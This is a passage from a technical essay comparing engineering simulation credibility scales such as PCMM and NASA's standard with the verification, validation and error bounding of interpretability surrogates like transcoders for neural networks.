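A PCMM score describes how thoroughly a team has checked its simulation, not how accurate the simulation is. In one example from Oberkampf and colleagues, engineers begin to account for variation in the strength of welded joints and find that it has a large effect. Their score for handling uncertainty rises from 0 to 1. The predictions are no more accurate, but the decision-maker now knows how much they depend on weld strength. Oberkampf and colleagues report that users commonly mistake a rising score for improving accuracy.

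A poor model can reach the top level for validation, because level 3 requires careful comparisons, not good agreement. A simulation that predicts every temperature 30% too high can qualify if the team has measured that error thoroughly. Solution verification is the exception, because its levels 2 and 3 require the numerical error to be small.

The score a simulation needs depends on the decision it supports. Level 0 may be enough for a rough early study, level 1 for preliminary design and level 2 for final design. Level 3 is for cases such as certification that relies mainly on simulation. Higher levels take much more time and money, so a project shouldn't aim for level 3 everywhere by default.

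Oberkampf and colleagues recommend scoring the evidence with little regard to the project's targets, which makes the scores more objective, and then comparing the scores with the targets. Blattnig and Green's *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*, an early contribution to NASA's standard, also distinguishes the rigour a project requires from the rigour it has achieved.

### Scoring a brake disc

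Suppose a train manufacturer simulates the peak temperature of a new brake disc during an emergency stop, and wants to approve the disc without a full-scale test. The simulation would be the main evidence, so the company sets a target of 3 for every element. The invented scores below assume that the necessary peer reviews have taken place.

| Element | What the team has done | Score | Shortfall |
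|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry and representation | Modelled every part as built, including bolts and gaps | 3 | 0 |
| Physics and materials | Used physics-based heat equations, with friction calibrated on small samples | 2 | 1 |
| Code verification | Tested all important algorithms and features with manufactured solutions | 3 | 0 |
| Solution verification | Estimated a small mesh error for peak temperature but not for other important outputs | 2 | 1 |
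| Validation | Made no comparison with a real brake | 0 | 3 |
| Uncertainty and sensitivity | Varied most inputs, keeping random variation separate from lack of knowledge | 2 | 1 |

Nobody has compared the simulation with a real brake, even though the average score of 2.0 sounds good enough for final design. If the pad presses unevenly on the disc and creates hot spots that the model leaves out, the true peak could be much higher, and the other five scores would be the same.

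If the company used the simulation only to choose which of several discs to test, it might set a target of 1 for validation. The score would still be 0, but the shortfall would be one level instead of three.

Oberkampf and colleagues strongly advise against averaging, which they compare to calculating the strength of a chain from the average strength of its links. They accept that managers will often insist on a summary, and recommend always reporting the minimum, average and maximum together. For the brake disc these are 0, 2.0 and 3. They summarise their own example, a system with four subsystems and therefore 24 scores, as 0, 1.1 and 2.0. A reader can tell from the minimum that at least one of the 24 scores is zero, but not that three are, one each in code verification, solution verification and uncertainty.

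### NASA's credibility scale

NASA decided to write a standard for models and simulations after the loss of the Space Shuttle Columbia in 2003. Babula, Bertch and colleagues, in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, describe the first permanent version, issued in 2008. It graded simulation results from 0 to 4 on eight factors. Several resembled PCMM elements, but NASA also graded the model's record of use and the qualifications of the people involved:

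| Level | Record of use | Qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passes simple tests | Engineering or science degree |
| 2 | Used before for critical decisions | Formal training and experience in simulation |
| 3 | Earlier predictions later confirmed by mission data | Advanced degree or extensive experience, and knowledge of recommended practice |
| 4 | De facto standard | Extensive experience with this particular model |

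A model's track record can be valuable evidence, but the order of the top two levels is questionable. Engineers may use a model widely because it is convenient, while a prediction that a mission later confirms is direct evidence of accuracy.

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), the current version, assesses a model separately from its results. Five factors concern the model's development: the origin of its data, verification, validation, technical review and management. Another six concern a particular use of the model: how well that use fits the model, the origin of the inputs, uncertainty, sensitivity, technical review and management.

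The record of use is now part of the first of these six factors. For level 4, the proposed use must lie within the validation domain and be nearly identical to earlier uses. A model being used for the first time can score no higher than 1 on this factor, however well engineers have validated it. Qualifications no longer receive a score, but reports to decision-makers must describe the education, training and experience of the people who built and ran the model. This change seems sensible, because a degree is weak evidence that a particular result is right, but decision-makers may still want to know if a beginner produced it.

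NASA's validation levels also depend partly on accuracy. Every level above 1 requires the results to compare favourably with reference data, and each project must define what that means. The simulation that was 30% too hot could reach the top PCMM level, but it would score no higher than 1 on NASA's scale unless the project accepted errors of that size. Because projects set their own criteria, two models with the same score can have very different errors. The standard requires at least some overlap between the uncertainty ranges of the model and the data, but poor measurements make that easier to achieve.

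Engineers can also validate a surrogate against a higher-fidelity model if that model meets the conditions for the same validation level. This requirement keeps a surrogate from scoring higher on validation than the simulation it approximates, although the surrogate's error can still add to the simulation's.

Under NASA's standard, each project chooses its own minimum levels and reports any shortfall. If engineers use a model outside its permitted uses or its validation domain, they must attach a warning that states which limit they exceeded, by how much, and the likely consequences. NASA's handbook for applying the standard now includes guidance on artificial intelligence models (NASA, 2026).

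### Turning levels into numbers

Maturity levels, like the NRC's levels of evidence for boiling models, only show rank. Averaging them treats the steps between levels as equal, which nobody has established.

Suppose a second brake simulation scores 3 for code verification and 2 for everything else. It averages 2.17, so it ranks above the first simulation, which averages 2.0. If we relabel the top level as 10 instead of 3, the evidence and the order of the levels stay the same, but the ranking reverses because the first simulation now averages 4.33 and the second 3.33.

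Taking the lowest score avoids this problem. Early drafts of NASA's 2008 standard used a weighted average of the eight factors, but the final version used the lowest score. But a project with a zero on one factor can't raise its overall score by improving the others. The 2008 standard also kept a weighted average within five of the factors, where technical review could count for up to 30%. As Babula and colleagues point out, a factor with no acceptable evidence and a perfect review could therefore score 1.2. The 2024 standard advises against combining factors and doesn't allow partial credit.

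*A framework for assessment of predictive capability maturity*, from North Carolina State University, takes a more elaborate approach to the validation of nuclear reactor codes. It combines several techniques:

1. Engineers draw the argument for the code in goal structuring notation, a type of diagram that breaks a claim into smaller claims and links them to evidence. These smaller claims concern the validation results, the relevance of the data, and the quality of the process that produced the evidence.
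2. They use the analytic hierarchy process, which turns comparisons between pairs of factors into weights. If experts consider the test results three times as important as the relevance of the data, for example, the weights for those two factors are 75% and 25%.
3. They convert the diagram into a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, to calculate how likely each claim is to have reached each maturity level.
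4. They summarise the distance between the achieved maturity and the target as a number from 0 to 1.

The last step requires a value for each level, so the problem of unequal steps between levels returns. Suppose the network gives a 60% chance of level 1, 30% of level 2 and 10% of level 3, and the target is level 3. In a simple version of the calculation, we could value levels 0 to 3 at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The expected value is then 0.5, so the distance from the target is also 0.5. If experts instead valued the levels at 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, the distance would be 0.72. The method makes these judgements explicit, so reviewers can challenge them, but the result still depends on them.

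The framework's case study assessed the validation of a thermal-hydraulic code for predicting departure from nucleate boiling, the transition behind the DNBR limit. It shows how engineers can compare parts of the evidence and identify the largest gaps in modelling, data and process quality. To learn whether the distance is a good guide to reliability, engineers would also have to check whether codes with smaller distances make better predictions.

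### Whether assessors agree

*Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model* (Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, 2013) describes the PCMM as an "expert elicitation tool", so its scores are structured expert opinions. Two assessors might disagree about whether a simplification is "significant" or "limited", or whether an experiment is directly relevant. Fractional scores make more disagreement possible.

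No published study seems to have had several teams independently score the same simulation. Such a study would have to correct for chance agreement, because two assessors who each chose between 1 and 2 at random, with equal probability, would agree on about half of their scores.

A score can depend heavily on what counts as an internal review. Babula and colleagues applied the 2008 scale to a vibration model of the James Webb Space Telescope, scoring the evidence that NASA expected to have before launch. A team at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center was checking the contractor's models by building its own. Because Goddard also managed the telescope project, this counted as an internal review, and verification scored 2 for technical review. If a team at another NASA centre had done the same work, the score would have been 4. With technical review weighted at 30%, this would have raised the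 verification factor by 0.6.

It is reasonable to reward independence, since Goddard had an interest in the project's success. But the PCMM creates a similar conflict, because Oberkampf and colleagues want people who know each element in detail to score it, and those people often work on the project. Oberkampf and colleagues warn these assessors to report the actual state of the work, not what would look good in a programme review.

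The usual reply to concerns about subjective scores is that the evidence behind a score matters more than the number. *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, by Swiler and Knupp, says that an assessment must include a discussion of that evidence. Readers can then see why an assessor gave a 2 and disagree with it. This makes the scores useful for finding gaps within a project, but it doesn't justify comparing scores from different teams.

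### A complete process and a wrong prediction

Barna Szabó of ESRD, a simulation software vendor, makes a more fundamental objection in an undated article. He argues that the ASME and NASA standards establish that a team has carried out suitable checks (credibility), but not that its predictions are accurate enough for the decision (reliability). A team could comply fully and still not know the error in the output it needs. In his example, engineers must calculate a spacecraft's margins of safety to within 3%, and a chart of maturity scores would not show whether they had done so.

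ESRD could benefit commercially if its customers followed Szabó's advice. He criticises older finite-element codes, recommends a way to control numerical error that he considers more efficient than refining the mesh, and urges organisations to make software vendors prove that they meet technical criteria for reliability.

His main point is nevertheless correct, and Oberkampf and colleagues make the same point when they separate maturity from accuracy. NASA's standard requires a report to include an estimate or description of the uncertainty in the results, but the report can comply by stating that none is available, in which case a manager would at least know that the information was missing.

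But Szabó's objection is too broad. VVUQ 20, which he also criticizes, estimates the model error in a specific variable. A NASA project can adopt the 3% limit as an acceptance criterion, and must then warn decision-makers if the simulation does not meet it.

Measured accuracy also has limits as a replacement for maturity scores. In the spacecraft example, Szabó treats the design rules and loads as given, so the 3% covers only numerical error. In another of his examples, a commander must decide whether to destroy a damaged military helicopter or have someone fly it 250 miles for repair, and needs to know the probability of a catastrophic failure on the way. Engineers are unlikely to have test data for that exact damage, so they can't look up the model's error. They have to judge how relevant their existing tests are and which uncertainties they have left out, and they can record those judgements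 in a maturity assessment.

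## Verification and validation of interpretability surrogates

To judge an interpretability surrogate, an assessor has to know how closely it matches the neural network it describes. This is easier in one respect than judging an engineering model, because the network is a computer program. Researchers can run it on any input and record every number it computes, without needing a wind tunnel or test reactor. But they also want the surrogate to show how the network reaches its answers, which is harder to check.

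### How researchers build the surrogates

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Most current models are transformers, which keep a long list of numbers for each token and update it in a series of layers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers for each token separately.

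The units inside an MLP, called neurons, are hard to interpret because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a surrogate with far more units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or the opponent's knight in a chess game.

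The simplest surrogates use the same two equations:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the numbers $x$ into feature activations $z$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The decoder then combines the active features into an approximation $\hat y$ of some target $y$. The main types differ in what they approximate:

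- A sparse autoencoder takes the network's activations at one point and reconstructs those same activations, so $y = x$.
- A transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output.
- A cross-layer transcoder also predicts MLP outputs, but the features in one layer can contribute to the outputs of all later layers.

A sparse autoencoder can show which features are present at one point in the network. As Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, explain, it doesn't directly show how an MLP turns them into other features. A transcoder approximates that step itself, so researchers can trace the influence of one feature on another. A cross-layer transcoder gives shorter explanations when the same concept persists through many layers, because one feature can stand for it throughout. Its prediction for layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from that layer and all earlier ones:

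$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\, z_k + b_\ell$$

Training minimizes the squared error $\lVert \hat y - y\rVert^2$ plus a penalty for active features. A heavier penalty leaves fewer active features to interpret but usually makes the approximation worse.

These surrogates can be very large. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer language model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) used their open-source library, *CLT-Forge*, to train one with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B, which has roughly a billion parameters, in 17 hours on eight GPUs.

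A replacement model is the original network run with the transcoders' predictions in place of the MLP outputs. Researchers usually leave attention unchanged, so the replacement model is only partly simplified. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, however, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse replacements for both the MLPs and the attention of Leela Chess Zero.

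### Error terms

Replacement models often give different answers from the network, so researchers who want to explain one answer build a local replacement model. They run the network on a single prompt, record the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's prediction, and add that difference to the prediction as a constant error term. They also fix the attention patterns and some scaling factors at their values from that run. The local model then reproduces the network's output on that prompt exactly, apart from rounding.

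Suppose an MLP computes $x^2$ and the transcoder has learned $2x$. At $x = 3$ the MLP returns 9 and the transcoder returns 6, so the error term is 3. Adding this constant to the transcoder's output gives the local model $2x + 3$, which matches the MLP exactly at $x = 3$. At $x = 4$, however, the local model gives 11 and the MLP gives 16. A transcoder that always returned zero would also match at $x = 3$, with an error term of 9, so an exact match on the original prompt is no evidence that the transcoder is good.

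Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away. The comparison slightly overstates the local model's accuracy, because a first-order Taylor approximation matches the function's slope as well as its value, and the slope determines how the output responds to a small change in the input. In the example, the true slope at $x = 3$ is 6, but the local model's slope is 2. The error term corrects the local model's value but not its slope.

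Calibration has the same weakness. After engineers adjusted the heat exchanger model to match one measurement, its prediction at twice the coolant flow was 40 watts too high.

Researchers use the local model to draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are tokens, features, error terms and possible outputs, and whose edges show how strongly each node directly affects later ones. Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. A reader can see that an error term pushed the network towards its answer, but not what the term represents or which words in the prompt produced it. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also shows what information passed between tokens but not why attention selected it.

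Two scores measure how much of an attribution graph the features account for. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) defines the replacement score as the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that flows through the chosen features. The completeness score is the share of the edges entering the graph's nodes that come from those features, weighted by their influence on the output. High completeness is easier to achieve because the score is calculated from each step separately. For example, in a simple chain where features supply 90% of the influence at each step and error terms supply the rest, completeness is 0.9, but after three steps only 0.9³, or about 73%, of the influence has passed through features at every step.

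Birardi and Paulo gave the language model Gemma-2-2B a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and sorted 458 of its features into eight labelled groups. The resulting graph had a replacement score of 0.53 and a completeness score of 0.83, compared with 0.30 and 0.70 for a hand-labelled graph with 21 features. Even in the higher-scoring graph, almost half of the influence on the answer bypasses the labelled features.

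### Two readings of agreement with the network

Engineers would call comparing a reduced-order model with its full-order model part of verification, because both are calculations and the comparison measures how accurately one reproduces the other. The same applies to a transcoder and the MLP it approximates. The MLP is the full-order model, and researchers can compute the surrogate error, the difference between the two outputs, at any input.

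If agreement with the network is verification, researchers should verify a surrogate the way engineers verify a simulation, by testing the training code on a problem with a known answer, measuring the error in each quantity that matters, and checking whether that error shrinks as the surrogate grows. Ameisen and colleagues found that surrogates with more features agreed more closely with the network. But, as with most learned surrogates, no theory predicts how fast the error should fall, so they can't extrapolate to a perfect surrogate.

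Researchers have attempted at least one test with a known answer. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies circuit tracing to a mechanism that researchers had already studied. This is a weaker check than a manufactured solution because their knowledge of the mechanism comes from earlier experiments on the network. Testing the method on a network built by hand to compute its answer in a specified way would be closer to a manufactured solution.

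Verification should also cover the data a surrogate learns from. Storing activations from every layer takes terabytes, so CLT-Forge offers compression. One of its formats reduces storage by up to a factor of 3.6 but introduces a reconstruction error of 12.5%, so a transcoder trained on the compressed data learns from approximate activations.

The comparison can also reasonably be called validation. In an article on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of neural networks, Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath liken AI models to living organisms, whose mechanisms emerge without anyone programming them. Nobody wrote a specification for how a language model should find the capital of Texas, so researchers observe what it does and propose an explanation, as biologists do with a cell. On this view, the network takes the place of physical reality, and the surrogate and the labels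 people give its features are a theory about the network.

Validating an explanation requires different evidence from verifying it. Researchers have to state what they will use the explanation for and how much error that use can tolerate. Their test inputs have to resemble the inputs that matter for that use. They also need tests they did not use to build the explanation, preferably with predictions written down in advance. Instrument error hardly matters here, but they still need to report uncertainty because a different sample of prompts could give a different result.

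Whether a claim needs validation or only verification depends on what it describes. "This transcoder reproduces 80% of the variance in the MLP's output" compares two calculations, so verification is enough to support it. "The network identifies Texas before it answers Austin" describes how an observed object works, so it needs validation. Researchers can be right about the first claim and wrong about the second, for instance if they have mislabelled a feature that the transcoder reproduces perfectly.

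When a claim is about the network itself, an interpretability surrogate has an advantage over an engineering one, because the difference between the surrogate and the network is the whole error. A crash surrogate may match its simulation and still predict a real car's behavior poorly, because the simulation has its own error.

### What the fidelity figures measure

Researchers measure fidelity, the closeness of a surrogate to its network, in several ways that can give very different impressions. Top-token agreement is the share of prompts on which both models consider the same next token most likely. Kullback–Leibler divergence compares all the probabilities. If the network gives token $i$ a probability of $p_i$ and the surrogate gives it $q_i$, then

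$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Suppose the network gives two tokens probabilities of 51% and 49%, and the surrogate reverses them. The top token changes, but the divergence is only 0.0008. If the network gives 99% and 1% and the surrogate gives 60% and 40%, the top token is the same, but the divergence is 0.46. Neither top-token agreement nor divergence is sensitive to rare outputs. If the network gives a dangerous token a probability of 0.1% and the surrogate gives it 0.001%, the top token is the same and the divergence is less than 0.004.

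Explained variance applies to activations inside the network instead of its final output:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert \hat y - y\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert y - \bar y\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar y$ is the average activation. A surrogate that always returns this average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Explained variance, like the overall error of a reduced-order model, can hide a large error in the one output someone cares about.

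Two more studies report figures of this kind. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how Qwen-3 language models extract facts from conversations, decide which to store, and use them later. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) studies CLIP, a network that classifies images by comparing them with text descriptions.

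| Study | Network | Fidelity | Inputs behind the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer language model | Same top token in 50% of cases | Random prompts resembling training text, only where the network was right but less than 80% confident |
| Mao and colleagues | Qwen-3, four sizes | Same top token in 97.3% to 98.7%; divergence 0.0004 to 0.0026 | 150 prompts per size from three memory tasks, one token position in each |
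| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | Explained variance 0.7 to 0.8; replacement score 0.8; completeness 0.95 | Not named in the evaluation section |
| Chatzoudis and colleagues | CLIP, two versions | Explained variance 0.85 to 0.95 | Images from the three datasets used in training, averaged over layers and parts of the image |
| Lin and colleagues | Leela Chess Zero | Explained variance above 0.6 for every replaced part | Randomly sampled chess positions, one layer at a time |

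The 98.7% for the Qwen-3 surrogates can't be compared directly with the 50%, because Ameisen and colleagues left out tokens that the network predicted with high confidence, which they considered boring and which are probably easier to match. Suppose a surrogate agrees with its network on 50% of hard tokens and 95% of easy ones. If 70% of the tokens in ordinary text are easy, it scores 50% on the filtered test and 81.5% on ordinary text. The filter also removed every case in which the network was wrong, and those are often the cases that people most want to explain.

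Mao and colleagues tested prompts that all ended in one of three fixed formats. With 150 prompts for each model, the gap between 97.3% and 98.7% is two prompts. In describing this test, they don't specify whether the replacement models included error terms. If they did, near-perfect agreement would follow by construction, and the small differences could come from rounding. Anyone who reports such a figure needs to state whether error terms were included, because that determines whether the figure measures the transcoders at all.

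The image study shows how much depends on whether the surrogate runs on the network's activations or its own. The explained variance in the table comes from giving each layer's transcoder the network's true activations. In a full replacement model, each layer instead receives the slightly wrong results of the layers before it, so errors can build up, as they do from one time step to the next in a simulation. Chatzoudis and colleagues measured the effect on classification accuracy for the version of CLIP that divides images into larger patches:

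| Dataset | Explained variance | Original accuracy | Last two layers replaced | All twelve layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.91 | 61.65% | 61.20% | 51.12% |
| COCO | 0.91 | 43.12% | 43.10% | 39.12% |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.90 | 80.42% | 80.58% | 68.90% |

Replacing the MLPs only for the token that summarises the whole image left accuracy almost unchanged, even when this was done in all twelve layers. The drop in accuracy came from replacing them for the tokens that represent individual patches.

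Explained variance also did not reliably predict which surrogate would work best. On COCO, another type of transcoder had a lower explained variance (0.89) but kept more of the accuracy (40.06%). Draye and colleagues similarly describe reconstruction error as a proxy for the replacement score. When they trained on that score directly, the results were unstable.

Accuracy is a poor measure of fidelity. In one test, replacing the last five layers raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 61.65% to 62.85%, so the surrogate disagrees with the network on at least 1.2% of the images. Even two models with equal accuracy may disagree on many more, because they can make mistakes on different images.

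Mazur and colleagues trained transcoders for FLUX.1, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps. At the three points in the network they tested, the transcoders were as accurate as sparse autoencoders of the same design, or slightly more accurate, for the same number of active features. The transcoders had to be given the current step. Without it, the transcoders for the text part of the network had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. Averaging the error over all steps could therefore hide the fact that a surrogate works well at only some of them.

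### Testing the mechanism

Suppose one network finds the capital of the state containing Dallas in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, while another has memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. Both give the same answer, so comparing their outputs on this prompt cannot distinguish them. Researchers can instead intervene by replacing the internal representation of Texas with that of California. The first network should then answer Sacramento, while the second should still answer Austin.

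Birardi and Paulo ran experiments of this kind on Gemma-2-2B. For each pair of states, they suppressed the features labelled with one state's city, name or capital and amplified the corresponding features for the other state. They let attention respond normally, so the effects had to persist in the running network. The answer changed to the intended capital in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% when they used the same number of random features from the same layers and 4.2% when they used features chosen only for their influence on the output.

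The controls show that the labels pick out features with the right kind of effect, but they don't establish the two-step explanation. A pair counted as a success if any of seven feature combinations worked at any of the strengths tried, and the default was to amplify features by a factor of 20. Some combinations included features for the answer itself, which could produce "Sacramento" without reasoning about California. Only the swaps limited to state features test the intermediate step.

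These controls matter because a surrogate can score well without capturing anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues (2025), cited by Birardi and Paulo, found that sparse autoencoders can get similar reconstruction and interpretability scores on trained transformers and on transformers with random weights.

The chess study includes an unusually direct check. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8% and ranks another move higher. Lin and colleagues switched off a feature that detects the player's own pawns, only on square g2, and the checkmating move's probability rose to 90.6%. Removing the g2 pawn from the board instead, without changing the network, raised it to 91.7%. The close match is good evidence that the feature carries the network's information about that pawn.

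Lin and colleagues also argue that the pawn makes the network overrate its defensive commitments, but the evidence for this is weaker. Intervening on the features that are supposed to link the pawn to the decision changed the move probabilities by only about two to four percentage points. The evidence also comes from a single position, which they selected as a case study.

To find out which features matter in each memory task, Mao and colleagues set ten features to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing random features in the same layers. In the model with 4 billion parameters, zeroing the features for extracting facts lowered the probability of the network's chosen token by about 0.70 more than zeroing random ones did. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the difference was 0.004, too small to distinguish from zero.

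They argue that poor transcoders can't explain the missing effect, because the smallest replacement model agreed with the network on 98.7% of tokens. But agreement in outputs doesn't show that the transcoders separated the computation into the right features. The small model may lack a concentrated mechanism, as they suggest, or its mechanism may run through attention, which they held fixed.

It also matters whether researchers intervene on the network or on the surrogate. Chatzoudis and colleagues scored how much each layer contributes to the final layer's reconstructed output. Removing the highest-scoring contribution lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 80.54% to 74.94%, while keeping only the top four of twelve left it at 80.56%. They present this as proof that the scores are faithful. But they removed parts of the transcoder's reconstruction, so the test shows which parts of the surrogate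 carry the useful information. The contributions of the network's own layers may be different.

Researchers can also fool themselves when they judge the results. Mazur and colleagues built about 150 attribution graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the later intervention succeeded. In ten experiments, annotators compared images with and without the intervention, not knowing which was which, and chose from answers fixed in advance. This protects against wishful judgement, just as withholding test data from the analysts who prepare a simulation does. The network tends to give an object its usual colour, and in one comparison, intervening on features chosen from a graph corrected this more often than intervening on the target feature alone. The transcoders cover only 16 of the network's 57 blocks, so the graphs describe only part of the process that produces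 an image.

Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how closely a surrogate's responses to such changes match the network's. In their experiments, the responses were generally qualitatively consistent with the attribution graphs, with some deviations. That supports using a graph to suggest how a network works, but not yet to predict the size of an effect.

### Familiar inputs and new ones

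Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning about fidelity scores in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as ([]{}), in which every closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opening one. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The trained networks were almost perfectly accurate on new arrangements of brackets, but about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

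Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second attention layer. They ran 1,000 training strings through the network and found the directions in which the vectors that control attention varied most. A simplified model that kept only the top four directions made the same predictions as the original in nearly 100% of cases when the arrangement of brackets had appeared in training. On unseen arrangements, its predictions often differed from the original's, which were still correct. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have greatly underestimated how well the network generalised.

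A surrogate can also make a network look more capable than it is. Earlier work had found that transformers trained on such strings give almost all of their final-layer attention to the most recent unmatched opening bracket, so Friedman and colleagues simplified the network by making it attend only to the highest-scoring token. This version matched the original closely except on the deepest strings, where it was slightly more accurate than the original.

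Similar gaps appeared in larger networks that predicted the next character of code. The networks were trained on Java functions with limited nesting and tested on deeper nesting and other programming languages. The gaps tended to be larger for predictions that depend on a precise rule, such as matching a bracket, than for those with several clues in the nearby text.

The directions with the most variation aren't always the ones a network needs. If one feature has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1, a surrogate that keeps only the first explains 99% of the variance but loses the second completely. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a simplified network that identified an easy feature perfectly with only two directions kept, but identified a harder feature no better than chance until at least four were kept.

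The networks in the 2023 experiments were tiny by current standards, and the simplifications were cruder than a transcoder with millions of features. The gaps found there therefore don't indicate how large the gaps are in current surrogates. But transcoders also learn from a sample of activations, so they can miss a feature that hardly varied in that sample.

According to work from 2025 and 2026, a surrogate can also receive unfamiliar inputs when the user's prompt is ordinary. Ameisen and colleagues point out that their transcoders learned from the original network's activations, but in a replacement model they receive activations which that model has produced itself, and these differ from anything in the training data. This can reduce a surrogate's accuracy even on pictures from a familiar dataset, as in the drop from 80.42% to 68.90% on ImageNet-100.

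Birardi and Paulo tested whether their labelling method transfers between subjects. They developed it on state capitals, then applied it unchanged to three other kinds of question. Swaps succeeded in 77.8% of pairs for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters' first names. Random features did worse in every case, but a researcher who had tested only capitals and books would have expected far better results for painters.

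The bracket experiments measured fidelity separately on familiar and deliberately unfamiliar inputs, but none of the fidelity figures for language or chess networks in the first table separates the two. A developer could easily add this comparison, because the network's own output is the correct answer for every new input. For example, they could score a transcoder trained on English prose separately on English prose, computer code and another language, with the error terms switched off.

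## Error bounds and domain limits for interpretability surrogates

Researchers can run both the network and its surrogate, so they can measure the surrogate's output error exactly on any prompt. Language models answer quickly enough that researchers can often do this for every prompt.

Researchers still need a bound for prompts that nobody has run. If a developer uses a surrogate to argue that a network will never help with a certain kind of request, the argument covers millions of future prompts, and some users will search for exceptions.

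### How errors grow from layer to layer

The simplest bound follows the error through the network one layer at a time. The network and the replacement model start from the same input, but after the first layer the replacement model works with slightly wrong activations. Let $E_\ell$ be the size of the difference between their activations after layer $\ell$. Part of it comes from the error already present, which the layer may magnify, and the rest from replacing the layer itself:

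$$E_\ell \;\le\; K_\ell\,E_{\ell-1} + \varepsilon_\ell$$

Here $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the largest difference between the original layer and its replacement when both receive the same input. The sensitivity $K_\ell$, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant, is the largest factor by which the original layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. Applying the inequality to all $L$ layers in turn gives

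$$E_L \;\le\; \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \varepsilon_\ell\,K_{\ell+1}K_{\ell+2}\cdots K_L,$$

so each layer's error is multiplied by the sensitivities of all the layers after it.

Suppose a network has 12 layers, each with an error of 0.01. If every sensitivity is 1, the errors simply add up to 0.12. If every sensitivity is 1.5, the bound is

$$0.01 \times \frac{1.5^{12} - 1}{1.5 - 1} \approx 2.6,$$

and the first layer alone contributes 0.86. If the activations have a length of about 1, this bound is useless, because a surrogate that always returned zero would have an error of only 1. With 36 layers, as in the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, the same figures would give a bound of about 44,000.

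A sensitivity of 1.5 is easy to reach. Each part of a transformer adds its output to its input, so if the output can change by half as much as the input, the sum can change by 1.5 times as much. Attention also multiplies activations together, so its sensitivity grows with their size.

The bound is loose because it assumes that every layer magnifies the error as much as it can, which would require the error leaving each layer to point in exactly the direction that the next layer magnifies most. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the effect within a single attention layer. The part of the calculation that their explanation left out was a product of four matrices. Multiplying the matrices showed that entries in the same row differed by at most 1.85. Multiplying the matrices' largest stretching factors instead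 gave a bound of 43 on this difference, and a cruder measure of matrix size gave 2,732. A method that first removed the largest components of each matrix reduced the bound to 5.67.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a similar layer-by-layer bound for crosscoders, surrogates that reconstruct the activations of many layers from one shared list of features. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the bound within a single MLP layer was informative, but the bound for the whole network was too large to rule anything out. Much of the difficulty comes from several features acting on the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of the features' combined effect on a neuron. A training penalty raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, so a proof that tracks only one feature per neuron would leave less unexplained.

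The per-layer errors $\varepsilon_\ell$ are also hard to obtain. Each must be a maximum over every activation the replacement model could produce, but testing finds only the largest error among the activations tested. Most transformers rescale activations before each MLP, which keeps their length roughly constant, so researchers could try to maximise the error over all activations of that length. Text could produce almost none of those activations, so the maximum could be far larger than any error that occurs in use. A realistic maximum would cover only the activations that text can produce, and nobody has a usable description of that set.

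### Comparing two networks over a region

Formal verification can bound a surrogate's error over a continuous region if the tool analyses the surrogate and the original together. Suppose a network computes $3x$ and its surrogate computes $2.9x$, for $x$ between 0 and 1. Bounding the outputs separately gives ranges of 0 to 3 and 0 to 2.9, so the difference could be anything from −2.9 to 3. Analysing the difference directly gives $0.1x$, which can't exceed 0.1.

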